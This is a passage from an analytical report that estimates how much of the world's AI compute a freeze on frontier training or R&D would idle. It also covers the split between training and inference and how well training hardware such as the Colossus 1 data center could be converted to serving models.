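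Finally, the estimates are a year old. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled, and Epoch AI expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry. If both quadrupled in 2026 while the world total tripled again, their combined share would be about 24%, up from 18%. The five developers would then have about 44% of the total, still within the range above, provided the other three kept their shares. Deals among the five don't affect the sum. When Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in May 2026, for example, about 280,000 H100-equivalents moved from one frontier developer to another.

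The range could be out of date within a few years. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, two companies that start with 20% of world compute and keep growing at those rates would have about 80% within five years. If they still used half of their compute for R&D, a scope B freeze would idle 40% of the world's AI compute at those two companies alone.

### Other estimates of the split

Google and Meta published measurements of their own systems before ChatGPT existed. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) reported that inference used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy in each year from 2019 to 2021, and training about two-fifths. *Sustainable AI* (Wu et al., 2022) reported that about 70% of the power capacity of Meta's AI systems went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. These figures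 are better evidence than most later estimates because they came from inside the companies. But AI at these companies then mostly meant ranking, recommendation, search and translation, so the figures are a poor guide to a frontier developer today. They do show that inference was already the larger part of AI computing at two of the biggest users years before people began to talk about a shift toward it.

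The best-known figure from a chip seller is Nvidia's. On February 21, 2024, Kress estimated that about 40% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the past year had been for AI inference. Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024) gives data-center revenue of $47.5 billion for the fiscal year, so inference would have accounted for about $19 billion. Nvidia's chips can do both jobs and the company can't see everything customers do with them, which is presumably why Kress called the figure an estimate. The figure also excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

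Kress updated the figure slightly on the August 2024 earnings call, to more than 40% over the previous four quarters. Since then Nvidia has talked about inference a great deal but has been less forthcoming with percentages. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared on BG2 Pod's *NVIDIA* (2025) in September 2025, it was the host, Brad Gerstner, who said that inference brought in over 40% of revenue. Highlights from Nvidia's March 2026 conference included the claim that AI "was defined by training" and now "is defined by inference", but no figure for inference's share. On the May 2026 call, Huang told analysts that Nvidia was "growing share in inference", meaning its share of the market for inference chips, not inference's share of Nvidia's sales.

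Market researchers have published splits between training and inference for the whole industry. Deloitte included one in its predictions for 2026, and others appear in McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads*, TrendForce's *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026) and Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026).

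| Source | Date | What it divides | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Late 2025 | "All compute", with no unit given | One-third in 2023, half in 2025, two-thirds in 2026 |
| McKinsey | December 2025 | Gigawatts of data-center demand for AI | 48% in 2025, 60% in 2030 |
| TrendForce | May 2026 | AI servers shipped in 2026 | At most 45%; high-end training servers are about 55% |
| Futurum Group | August 2026 | Spending on AI infrastructure services | 26% in 2022, 59% in 2025, 72% in 2030 |

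Deloitte's figures have the weakest support. For all three years, Deloitte cites a single article that Rodrigo Liang published on the World Economic Forum's website on January 3, 2025, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 must have begun as forecasts. Liang was chief executive of SambaNova, which makes chips for inference, so he had a commercial interest in the prediction. Deloitte also describes post-training as a mix of training and inference, so its inference share may include rollouts that a freeze on R&D would stop.

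Deloitte's numbers are also hard to reconcile with the range for frontier R&D. If half of all compute went to training in 2025 and frontier R&D took 18% to 27%, training by everyone else took the remaining 23% to 32%, or 42% to 50% of the compute outside the five developers. For 2026, Deloitte puts training at only a third of compute. If the frontier's share stayed the same, everyone else would have cut training from nearly half of their compute to less than a quarter in one year, which seems unlikely.

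McKinsey predicts that inference will surpass training "by 2030", and its figures imply that this will happen as early as 2026. It puts training at 23.1 gigawatts in 2025, growing 22% a year, and inference at 20.9 gigawatts, growing 35% a year. At those rates, both reach about 28.2 gigawatts in 2026, and inference is ahead from then on. McKinsey's timing is therefore much closer to Deloitte's and Futurum's than "by 2030" suggests.

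McKinsey's total of 44 gigawatts of AI demand in 2025 is more puzzling. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips, 16 million H100-equivalents would need only about 18 gigawatts. Cooling, older chips and a broader definition of AI could explain part of the gap. McKinsey may also count capacity that customers have asked for but don't yet use.

Futurum's figures measure spending, and they cover only part of it. They put the 2025 market at $39.4 billion, with $23.1 billion for managed inference and $16.3 billion for training. Nvidia, by comparison, reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter in November 2026. Futurum's category presumably leaves out most of the chips that companies like Google and Meta run for themselves. This makes the figures a reasonable guide to what customers buy from AI platforms, but a weak guide to how the world's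 chips are used. Futurum also expects training spending to grow from $16.3 billion in 2025 to $42.2 billion in 2030, even as training's share of the market falls.

TrendForce, a chip-industry research firm, is the only one of the four to put training ahead of inference in 2026. However, it counts servers by type, and a server it classes as a training machine may be used only for inference. TrendForce notes that Nvidia markets its main systems for both purposes.

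According to the same release and the contents list of TrendForce's *2026 AI Server Outlook*, the five largest North American cloud companies will increase their training power by 56% in 2026 and their inference power by 122%. Both figures describe the same Nvidia racks, so the difference between them is not evidence of a rapid shift in use. TrendForce measures training power by how fast the racks calculate with 16-bit numbers and inference power by how fast they calculate with 4-bit numbers. Newer chips have improved more at 4-bit arithmetic, so inference power grows faster whatever the owners use the racks for.

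### Which estimates matter for a freeze

These sources disagree mainly because they measure different things. Nvidia and TrendForce look at new sales, which respond quickly to what buyers expect to need. Epoch AI estimates the stock of chips in use, including those from earlier years. Google and Meta each measured only their own operations, and both have large recommendation businesses.

Estimating the idled share requires knowing who is using the running chips and for what. None of the market estimates provides this. Their training shares include work that scope A and scope B would allow, such as a bank adapting a small model to its own documents or Meta retraining its recommenders. Their inference shares probably include rollouts and lab agents, which scope B would stop. So if two-thirds of AI compute is inference, a freeze would not necessarily idle the other third. The calculation from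 Epoch AI's estimates is rougher than some of the market figures appear to be, but it does estimate the idled share.

The estimate for scope C rests on a guess that 10% to 40% of the compute outside the five developers goes to training large models. The upper figure is training's share of Google's machine-learning energy in 2019 to 2021. It is probably too high, since much of that training involved models too small for the freeze to cover. Adding this outside training to frontier R&D gives 24% to 49% of world compute. The top of that range is close to the half that Deloitte assigned to training in 2025. The result also depends on whether the law counts a large recommender as a "large AI model". If it does, scope C would affect the advertising businesses of Meta and Google as well as their AI labs.

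The table shows the share of compute that a training freeze of each scope would idle, based on 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The figures include chips that their owners could put to other uses.

| Scope of freeze | Work forbidden | Idled share | H100-equivalents | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Final training runs above a set size | 2% to 6% | 0.3 to 1 million | Low: the final-run shares are old and come from three companies |
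| B | All frontier R&D compute | 18% to 27% | 2.8 to 4.3 million | Moderate: three of the five developers publish no split |
| C | Training of large models by anyone | 24% to 49% | 3.8 to 7.8 million | Very low: training outside the five developers is a guess |

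## Why has the balance moved toward inference, and could it move back?

Market estimates show inference taking a growing share of the world's AI compute since 2023, but the evidence from individual developers is mixed. Inference's share may have risen at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 but fallen at Anthropic between 2025 and early 2026. Customers and researchers both use far more computing than they did three years ago, and the balance depends on whose use grows faster.

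### Why serving grew

The simplest reason is that more people use AI. ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, and it had more than a billion a year later. If use per person stays the same, doubling the number of users about doubles the inference needed, but the developer doesn't have to train the model again.

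Answers have also become longer, although users may never see the extra text. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write a chain of thought before they answer, and the chips have to generate every token of it. Developers rarely publish the length of these chains. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that OpenAI's output rose from about 400 billion to 1.6 trillion tokens a day when it released its first reasoning models. The estimate is rough because Dean started from a remark Sam Altman made in February 2024 and guessed at the growth since then.

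Agents use even more tokens because they work through a task in many steps, running programs and reading files, and may continue for hours. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

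### A chat reply and an agent task

An agent uses so many tokens mainly because the model has to reread the history of the task at every step, including the instructions, files, commands and test results. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last, for a total of 1.275 million. A short chat with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer uses 1,000 tokens in total.

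Real tasks show a similar gap. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agentic coding tasks used, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning task. Repeated input caused most of the difference.

Token counts overstate the difference in computing, because servers can cache (store) intermediate results for text the model has already read. With perfect caching, the chips process each of the 50,000 tokens only once. The table assumes two operations per parameter per token for a model with 100 billion parameters, on H100s running at 10% of peak speed. For the reasoning model, it uses Dean's ratio of eight hidden tokens to each visible one, which is an assumption rather than a measurement.

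| Request | Tokens processed | Operations | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 2 seconds |
| Chat reply from a reasoning model | 5,000 | 1 × 10^15 | 10 seconds |
| Agent task, perfect caching | 50,000 | 1 × 10^16 | 1.7 minutes |
| Agent task, no caching | 1,275,000 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 43 minutes |

A real agent falls between the last two rows. Both figures are a little low, because the rule leaves out the extra arithmetic that a long history requires. Even by these low figures, a customer who gives an agent one task a day can need more computing than one who asks 49 short questions.

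Falling costs push the balance back toward training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that a developer pays for inference on every use but can spread the cost of training over many uses. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. If a new model does the same job with a tenth of the computing, demand for inference computing falls unless usage grows tenfold.

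### R&D grew too

R&D compute rose over the same period, even when final training runs got smaller. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure, which comes from a projection in The Information, would be 43% to 53% of the $17 billion to $21 billion that OpenAI probably spent on compute that year. That fits the roughly even split Epoch AI suggested, though Epoch AI may have used the same projection to reach it.

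Reinforcement learning was one cause. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that began with 100 times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute would be using equal amounts after eight months. Tripling post-training compute after that would double the total for the run, so Epoch AI didn't expect the pace to last much more than a year. Larger post-training runs also need more experiments first.

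Pretraining may also grow again. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good text or reinforcement-learning tasks.

Synthetic data takes a lot of compute because developers throw much of it away. Dean guesses that OpenAI used GPT-4o to generate about 500 trillion tokens in 2024 and kept roughly one in 16. By the same guess, synthetic data of all kinds took a fifth of the company's compute.

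The newest use is AI agents that do research. Willison (2026) described a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth close to nothing per day in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that it had reached $2,400 per day by October. These amounts are based on OpenAI's list prices for customers, and part of the rise came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

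Rollouts, synthetic data and research agents all count as inference by what the chips are doing, although a scope B freeze would stop them.

### Should a developer spend the same on both?

A developer can often get better results either by training a model more or by running it for longer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists techniques that shift compute toward training or toward inference. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, uses more compute in training but less for each answer. Repeated sampling, in which the model makes many attempts and a checker picks the best, needs less training but more compute for each answer.

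Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, argues that labs' ability to trade training compute for inference compute should keep the two at similar levels. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it, and that ten times as much training compute would let it get the same quality with a tenth as much inference compute. It could then use 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 to 20.

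The general result comes from looking at small changes. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on inference. Suppose that raising T by β% lets the developer cut I by α% without making the answers worse. The change adds βT/100 to the bill and takes αI/100 off it. If the saving is larger than the cost, the developer should train more, and if it is smaller, the developer should train less. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

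βT = αI

training's share = T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β)

If α and β are equal, training and inference should each get half the compute. If α is twice β, 1% more training saves 2% of inference, and training should get two-thirds. With 300 units split evenly, adding 1.5 units of training would save 3 units of inference. With 200 units for training and 100 for inference, adding 2 units of training would save only 2 units of inference, so the total would not fall any further. For training to get ten times as much compute as inference, α would have to be ten times β.

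The techniques Erdil considers are much less lopsided than that. Training a small model on extra data can replace a 5-fold increase in inference with a 16-fold increase in training. Repeated sampling, where answers are easy to check, can replace a 1,000-fold increase in training with a million-fold increase in inference. If those ratios also hold for small changes, the best share of compute for training is 37% in the first case and 67% in the second.

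The result fails when a developer can't use more training to make its models any smaller or cheaper to run. From then on, inference grows with the number of customers and training doesn't. That may already be common, since Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* reports that total inference compute over a model's life often greatly exceeds the compute used to train it. A developer also has to choose the size of a training run before it knows how many people will use the model. Training and inference compute also differ in price, because inference may depend more on memory speed and because compute bought later is usually cheaper.

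A bigger problem for estimating the effect of a freeze is that the argument covers only the training of a model, while most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final run. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost roughly $480 million by Denain and Wu's estimate, against $1.8 billion for inference. Training's share was 21% counting only those runs and 74% counting all R&D, so it can look far too low or far too high depending on what is counted. Erdil's model also assumes that a developer wants the cheapest way to reach a fixed quality. Frontier developers are trying to raise quality before their competitors do, which gives them a reason to spend more on R&D than the model implies.

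Under a scope B freeze, developers could no longer use more training to improve their models' answers. To get better answers from existing models, they would have to use more compute for inference.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The forecast divides the compute of a leading company, modeled on OpenAI, as follows.

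| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the scenario, agents produce research ideas faster than the company can test them, so it moves compute into experiments. It uses only 6% of its compute to run the agents because more agents would have too few chips for their experiments. It also delays releasing its best models and uses them internally. Compute for serving still grows from about 75,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 2 million in 2027 because the company's total compute grows 60-fold.

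The word "inference" can mislead, as the 2026 column shows. Serving, monitoring, synthetic data and research agents are all inference, and together they make up 54% of the company's computing. Dean puts post-training at 60% of training runs that year, and if half of that goes to rollouts, which are also inference, the total rises to 66%. An engineer at this company could correctly report that two-thirds of its computing was inference, even though customers used 28% and a scope B freeze would forbid 70%.

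Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. Its 2024 starting point looks doubtful, because it gives training runs 62% of R&D compute and experiments only 6%, while Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6%. Dean's training category also includes attempts at models that OpenAI never released, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Experiments probably took much more than 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so the later rise in their share would be smaller than in the table.

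### What laboratories did in 2026

Dean's forecast for serving matches Anthropic well. Dean expected serving customers to take 28% of a leading company's compute in 2026, and it took less than a third of Anthropic's in the first half of that year. The forecast matches OpenAI less well if serving really took half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, since Dean expected 30% for that year.

No laboratory has published the share of its compute that research agents use, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough guess. Daily use per researcher in October was worth $2,400 at the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, so the average must be well above the median. If 1,000 researchers averaged $10,000 a day for 250 working days, they would use $2.5 billion a year. OpenAI's compute spending would be about $50 billion to $60 billion in 2026 if it tripled again, which puts agents at 4% to 5%. These figures use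 list prices, which include a profit margin, so the true share could be half that. The estimate is close to the 4% that Dean forecast for 2026, but the headcount and the average are my guesses, and it could be wrong by a factor of three.

The growth rate is harder to reconcile with Dean's forecast that agents will level off at 6% of compute. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also values that use at list prices. Starting from 4%, two more doublings would take agents to 16% of OpenAI's compute, and five would take more than all of it. Growth has to slow soon, but agents could reach 10% or 20% before it does. In an OpenAI survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents. People who would make that trade may well accept fewer experiments in exchange for more agents.

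Other evidence measures how much work AI does rather than how much computing it uses. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. Faster research could lead a company to run more experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025, so experiments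 may not have taken a larger share of its compute.

### Which way next?

Small differences in growth can move the balance either way. If a developer starts with an even split, and its compute for serving customers quadruples each year while its compute for R&D triples, serving will take 64% of the total after two years and 76% after four. If the growth rates are reversed, serving's share will fall to 36% after two years and 24% after four.

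Funding also limits R&D. A developer that pays for all its compute out of revenue can spend on R&D only what is left after the cost of serving. With a gross margin of 40%, R&D can take at most 40% of its compute, and with a margin of 85%, at most 85%. Investors can lift that limit, as they did for Anthropic in 2025, when R&D took about 60% of its compute on a margin of 40%. If investors provided less money, the share of compute used to serve customers would probably rise at companies with low margins. Companies with high margins can pay for more research themselves, so rising customer demand can increase their R&D along with inference.

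The effect of a freeze depends partly on how easily compute can move from one kind of research to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest class of models, to more secure research environments after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI reports that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. This was one week at one company, and it covered only certain reinforcement-learning workloads. But a scope A freeze would create the same choice on a larger scale, and in this case researchers found other research for the chips almost immediately.

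## Can chips and data centers built for training serve models instead?

In August, OpenAI could reassign chips within a week because different kinds of research need much the same hardware. A scope B freeze would rule out all frontier research, so developers would have to use the chips for something else, mainly serving models. Most AI chips can serve models, but some do it far better than others because serving depends more on memory than training does.

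### Arithmetic and memory

To run a model, a chip fetches the parameters from its memory and does arithmetic with them. In training, and when a model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it fetches. Its speed then depends mainly on how fast it calculates. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the memory can deliver.

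Arithmetic intensity expresses this difference as a number:

arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved from memory

A chip's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to move one byte. A job that needs more operations per byte than this is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed; otherwise, it is limited by memory bandwidth. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends this comparison, called roofline analysis, for judging how well a chip suits a job.

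Caballo Compute's *InferBench* lists Nvidia's B200 with 192 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. It labels the peak as 8-bit speed, but the number matches Nvidia's figure for 16-bit arithmetic, so the calculation here uses 16-bit numbers throughout. The B200's break-even point is (2.25 × 10^15) ÷ (8 × 10^12), or about 281 operations per byte.

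Suppose the chip runs Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip moves all 140 gigabytes, which takes 17.5 milliseconds, and performs 140 billion operations, which take 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic intensity is 1 operation per byte, and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time.

Batching uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity by processing requests from many users together. Each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it generates one token for every user in the batch. With 100 users, it does 100 times as much arithmetic for nearly the same memory traffic. But memory must also hold the cached history of every conversation, which takes about 0.33 megabytes per token for this model. After loading the parameters, the B200 has 52 gigabytes left, enough for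 158 chats of 1,000 tokens each or three agents with histories of 50,000 tokens each.

| Job on one B200 | Operations per byte | Tokens per second, at most | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for one chat | 1 | 57 | Memory bandwidth |
| Writing for 158 chats at once | 117 | 6,600 | Memory bandwidth and size |
| Writing for three agents at once | 4 | 130 | Memory bandwidth and size |
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 2,000 | 16,000 | Arithmetic |

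These are theoretical maximums, and real servers fall well short of them. Frontier training runs process millions of tokens per batch, which puts them far above the break-even point.

The third row matters most for a freeze. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent tasks now dominate AI server traffic. The same chip generates about 50 times as many tokens for short chats as for agents, so the number of users a chip freed from training could serve depends heavily on the type of task.

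Software can also raise the intensity. With multi-token prediction, a model proposes several tokens and then checks them together, so one read from memory can yield more than one token. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reports a benchmark in which this cut the cost on Nvidia's GB300 racks from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, at 150 tokens per second per user.

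### What transfers poorly

A single server of older chips has too little memory for the largest models. According to GMI Cloud, an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a B200 has about 192. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so it fits in a server with eight B200s (1,536 gigabytes) but not in one with eight H100s (640 gigabytes). An operator could split the model across two H100 servers, but the links between servers are slower than those within one. Storing the model in 4-bit form would let it fit in one H100 server, but would leave only 140 gigabytes for users' conversation histories.

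H100s also lag behind B200s, especially at higher speeds. In SemiAnalysis's tests with a MiniMax model, the B200 delivered 4 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 when each user received 22 tokens per second, and 8.2 times as many at 110. Part of the gap comes from number formats, since the B200 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit.

Memory has long been the weaker part of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years. But the gap didn't widen from the H100 to the B200, as bandwidth grew 2.4-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed 2.3-fold.

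The networks in training clusters would be largely wasted if the chips served models instead. They link tens of thousands of chips, while each copy of a model in service needs between one and several dozen. The owner can't recover the money spent on the unused networking, but it doesn't stop the chips from serving models.

Serving does benefit from very fast links within a small group of chips. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that linked 72 chips. Clusters of eight-chip servers are therefore at a disadvantage in serving, even with a good network between the servers. Newer training clusters often use the 72-chip racks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, the types used in those racks, at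 the end of 2025. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

Data centers far from users can still handle many inference workloads. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a data center 3,000 kilometers away adds about 30 milliseconds to a round trip. In the example above, the B200 takes more than half that time to generate a single token. The delay could matter for voice calls or advertising auctions, but it hardly affects a chat and makes no difference to an agent that works for an hour.

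Reliability may be a bigger obstacle at such sites. Training can restart from a saved copy after a power failure, so a training site may have less backup power than paying customers would expect. Serving the same model from several sites would reduce the risk that a power failure interrupts service.

### What transfers well

Frontier developers already use Nvidia's GPUs for both training and inference, and Google's TPUs can also do both. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 bought and 600,000 rented, and uses them mainly for training but also for inference, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026). In the article's test on an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. All the chips used 8-bit numbers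 and none used multi-token prediction, so the test left out some of the techniques that help Nvidia's racks most.

Amazon's Trainium is the clearest case of a training chip being used to serve models, because Amazon named it for training. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips.

Chips that produce rollouts need the least conversion. They already run a model with serving software, so the operator only has to load a released model and connect it to customers. Because no user is waiting for a rollout, operators can set up these chips for large batches and slow individual responses. Chips set up this way would suit long agent tasks better than live chat unless the operator changed the settings.

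Poor software can make an otherwise suitable chip serve models slowly. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens per second with one model in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source serving program. A developer that had used a chip only for training might get a small fraction of its potential speed at first. The big developers have mostly done the software work already for the chips they use.

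### Colossus 1

The best example of a conversion from training to serving models is Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI built it to train its Grok models, and SpaceX later acquired xAI. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI.

Anthropic was short of computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). xAI could spare the site because it was training Grok 5 at a newer one, Colossus 2.

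Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. TechInformed lists a mix of H100, H200 and GB200 chips, and Epoch AI puts their total at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic said it expected access "within the month" and that the capacity would directly help Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*.

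At the same time, Anthropic doubled how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its coding agent, in each five-hour period. The Decoder reports that the input limit for the smallest business customers of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute, and the output limit from 8,000 to 80,000. For the largest customers listed, the input limit rose fivefold and the output limit doubled. These limits are maximums, so they don't show how much more Anthropic served.

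Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. At the full fee, the 35 months from July 2026 come to about $44 billion, but the notice period means Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any one time. If a freeze made computing cheaper, Anthropic could leave or bargain for a lower price within three months, and SpaceX could take the chips back just as quickly.

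The fee also covers some capacity at Colossus 2, so the price of Colossus 1 alone is unknown. If the fee covered only the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, it would come to about $7.80 per chip-hour. GMI Cloud advertises H100s at $2 an hour, H200s at $2.60 and GB200s at $8. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium, which would make sense if it needed chips immediately.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX could recover its infrastructure costs in under a month. It uses a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which SpaceX gave for its first Colossus 2 clusters in an earlier draft of the prospectus. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 1 would cost about $810 million, or less than $3,700 per GPU. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the $2.7 million figure must exclude them, and the real payback period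 must be much longer.

The conversion took at most about two months, including the ramp-up. It was an easy case, since Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs and needed no new chips or buildings. How much of Colossus 1 went to serving is less certain. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the capacity as for both training and inference, and Anthropic could have used it for research while moving other chips to customers. Either arrangement would show the same flexibility to shift compute to serving in a freeze. The lease also involved one site and one customer with a severe compute shortage, whereas a freeze would free many sites at once, and there might not be enough customers for all of them.

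### Are chips becoming more specialized?

Some newer hardware is for inference only. Peake reports that Nvidia absorbed the chip startup Groq in a $20 billion deal. Groq's chips keep the parameters in very fast memory on the processor itself, so they can generate tokens quickly for each user. But Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes of this memory, so Llama 3 70B in 16-bit form would need more than 600 chips. Cerebras, which now runs models for OpenAI, also relies on on-chip memory but builds a single processor the size of a dinner plate.

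Other designs split inference between two kinds of chip. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing prompts. That work depends mainly on arithmetic, so the chip can use cheaper memory than HBM. Other GPUs with faster memory then generate the answers.

Google has divided its newest TPUs into a training version, v8t, and an inference version, v8i. According to SemiAnalysis, v8i has a new network in place of the grid that links Ironwood chips to their neighbors. OpenAI has its own inference chip, Jalapeño. Its test results prompted Leiphone to ask in August, in *Jalapeño 跑分炸场，GPU 推理路线开始分裂？*, whether inference hardware was starting to diverge from GPUs.

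Specialized chips make fleets less interchangeable, but mostly because inference chips such as Groq's can't switch to training frontier models. A freeze wouldn't require that switch. The chips that would need new work are the ones now used for R&D, and most of those are general-purpose. A v8t can still run a finished model, but its owner would have to compete with v8i and similar chips that can do the same work more cheaply.

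The fleet could change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the Google TPUs it produces in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is an eighth of all the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If a large share of future shipments were training versions, a later freeze would leave more hardware that serves customers inefficiently.

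Two things weaken the case for specialized chips. Amazon once sold Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference, but Trainium ended up serving Claude on a large scale. Better software may also let ordinary GPUs take over work from specialized chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* discuss one such program, TileRT, as a possible threat to Groq and Cerebras in the market for very fast responses.

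### Ranking chips for inference

The H100-equivalent, the unit used for the idled share, measures only arithmetic speed. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic as fast as an H100, but it has 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory. The extra bandwidth and memory make it clearly better at generating answers, even though the two chips are equal for training by this measure.

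In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to deal with this problem (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), gains in inference performance can be much larger than gains in raw computing speed suggest.

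Rankings also depend on the test. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin rack led a benchmark of agent tasks, while Google's older Ironwood beat the B200 on performance per dollar in SemiAnalysis' simpler test. In another set of industry tests, NVIDIA had the highest total output in large systems, but AMD claimed to match or beat the B200 in several single-server tests, according to The Decoder. Buyers may therefore choose different chips depending on whether they want the cheapest tokens or the fastest.

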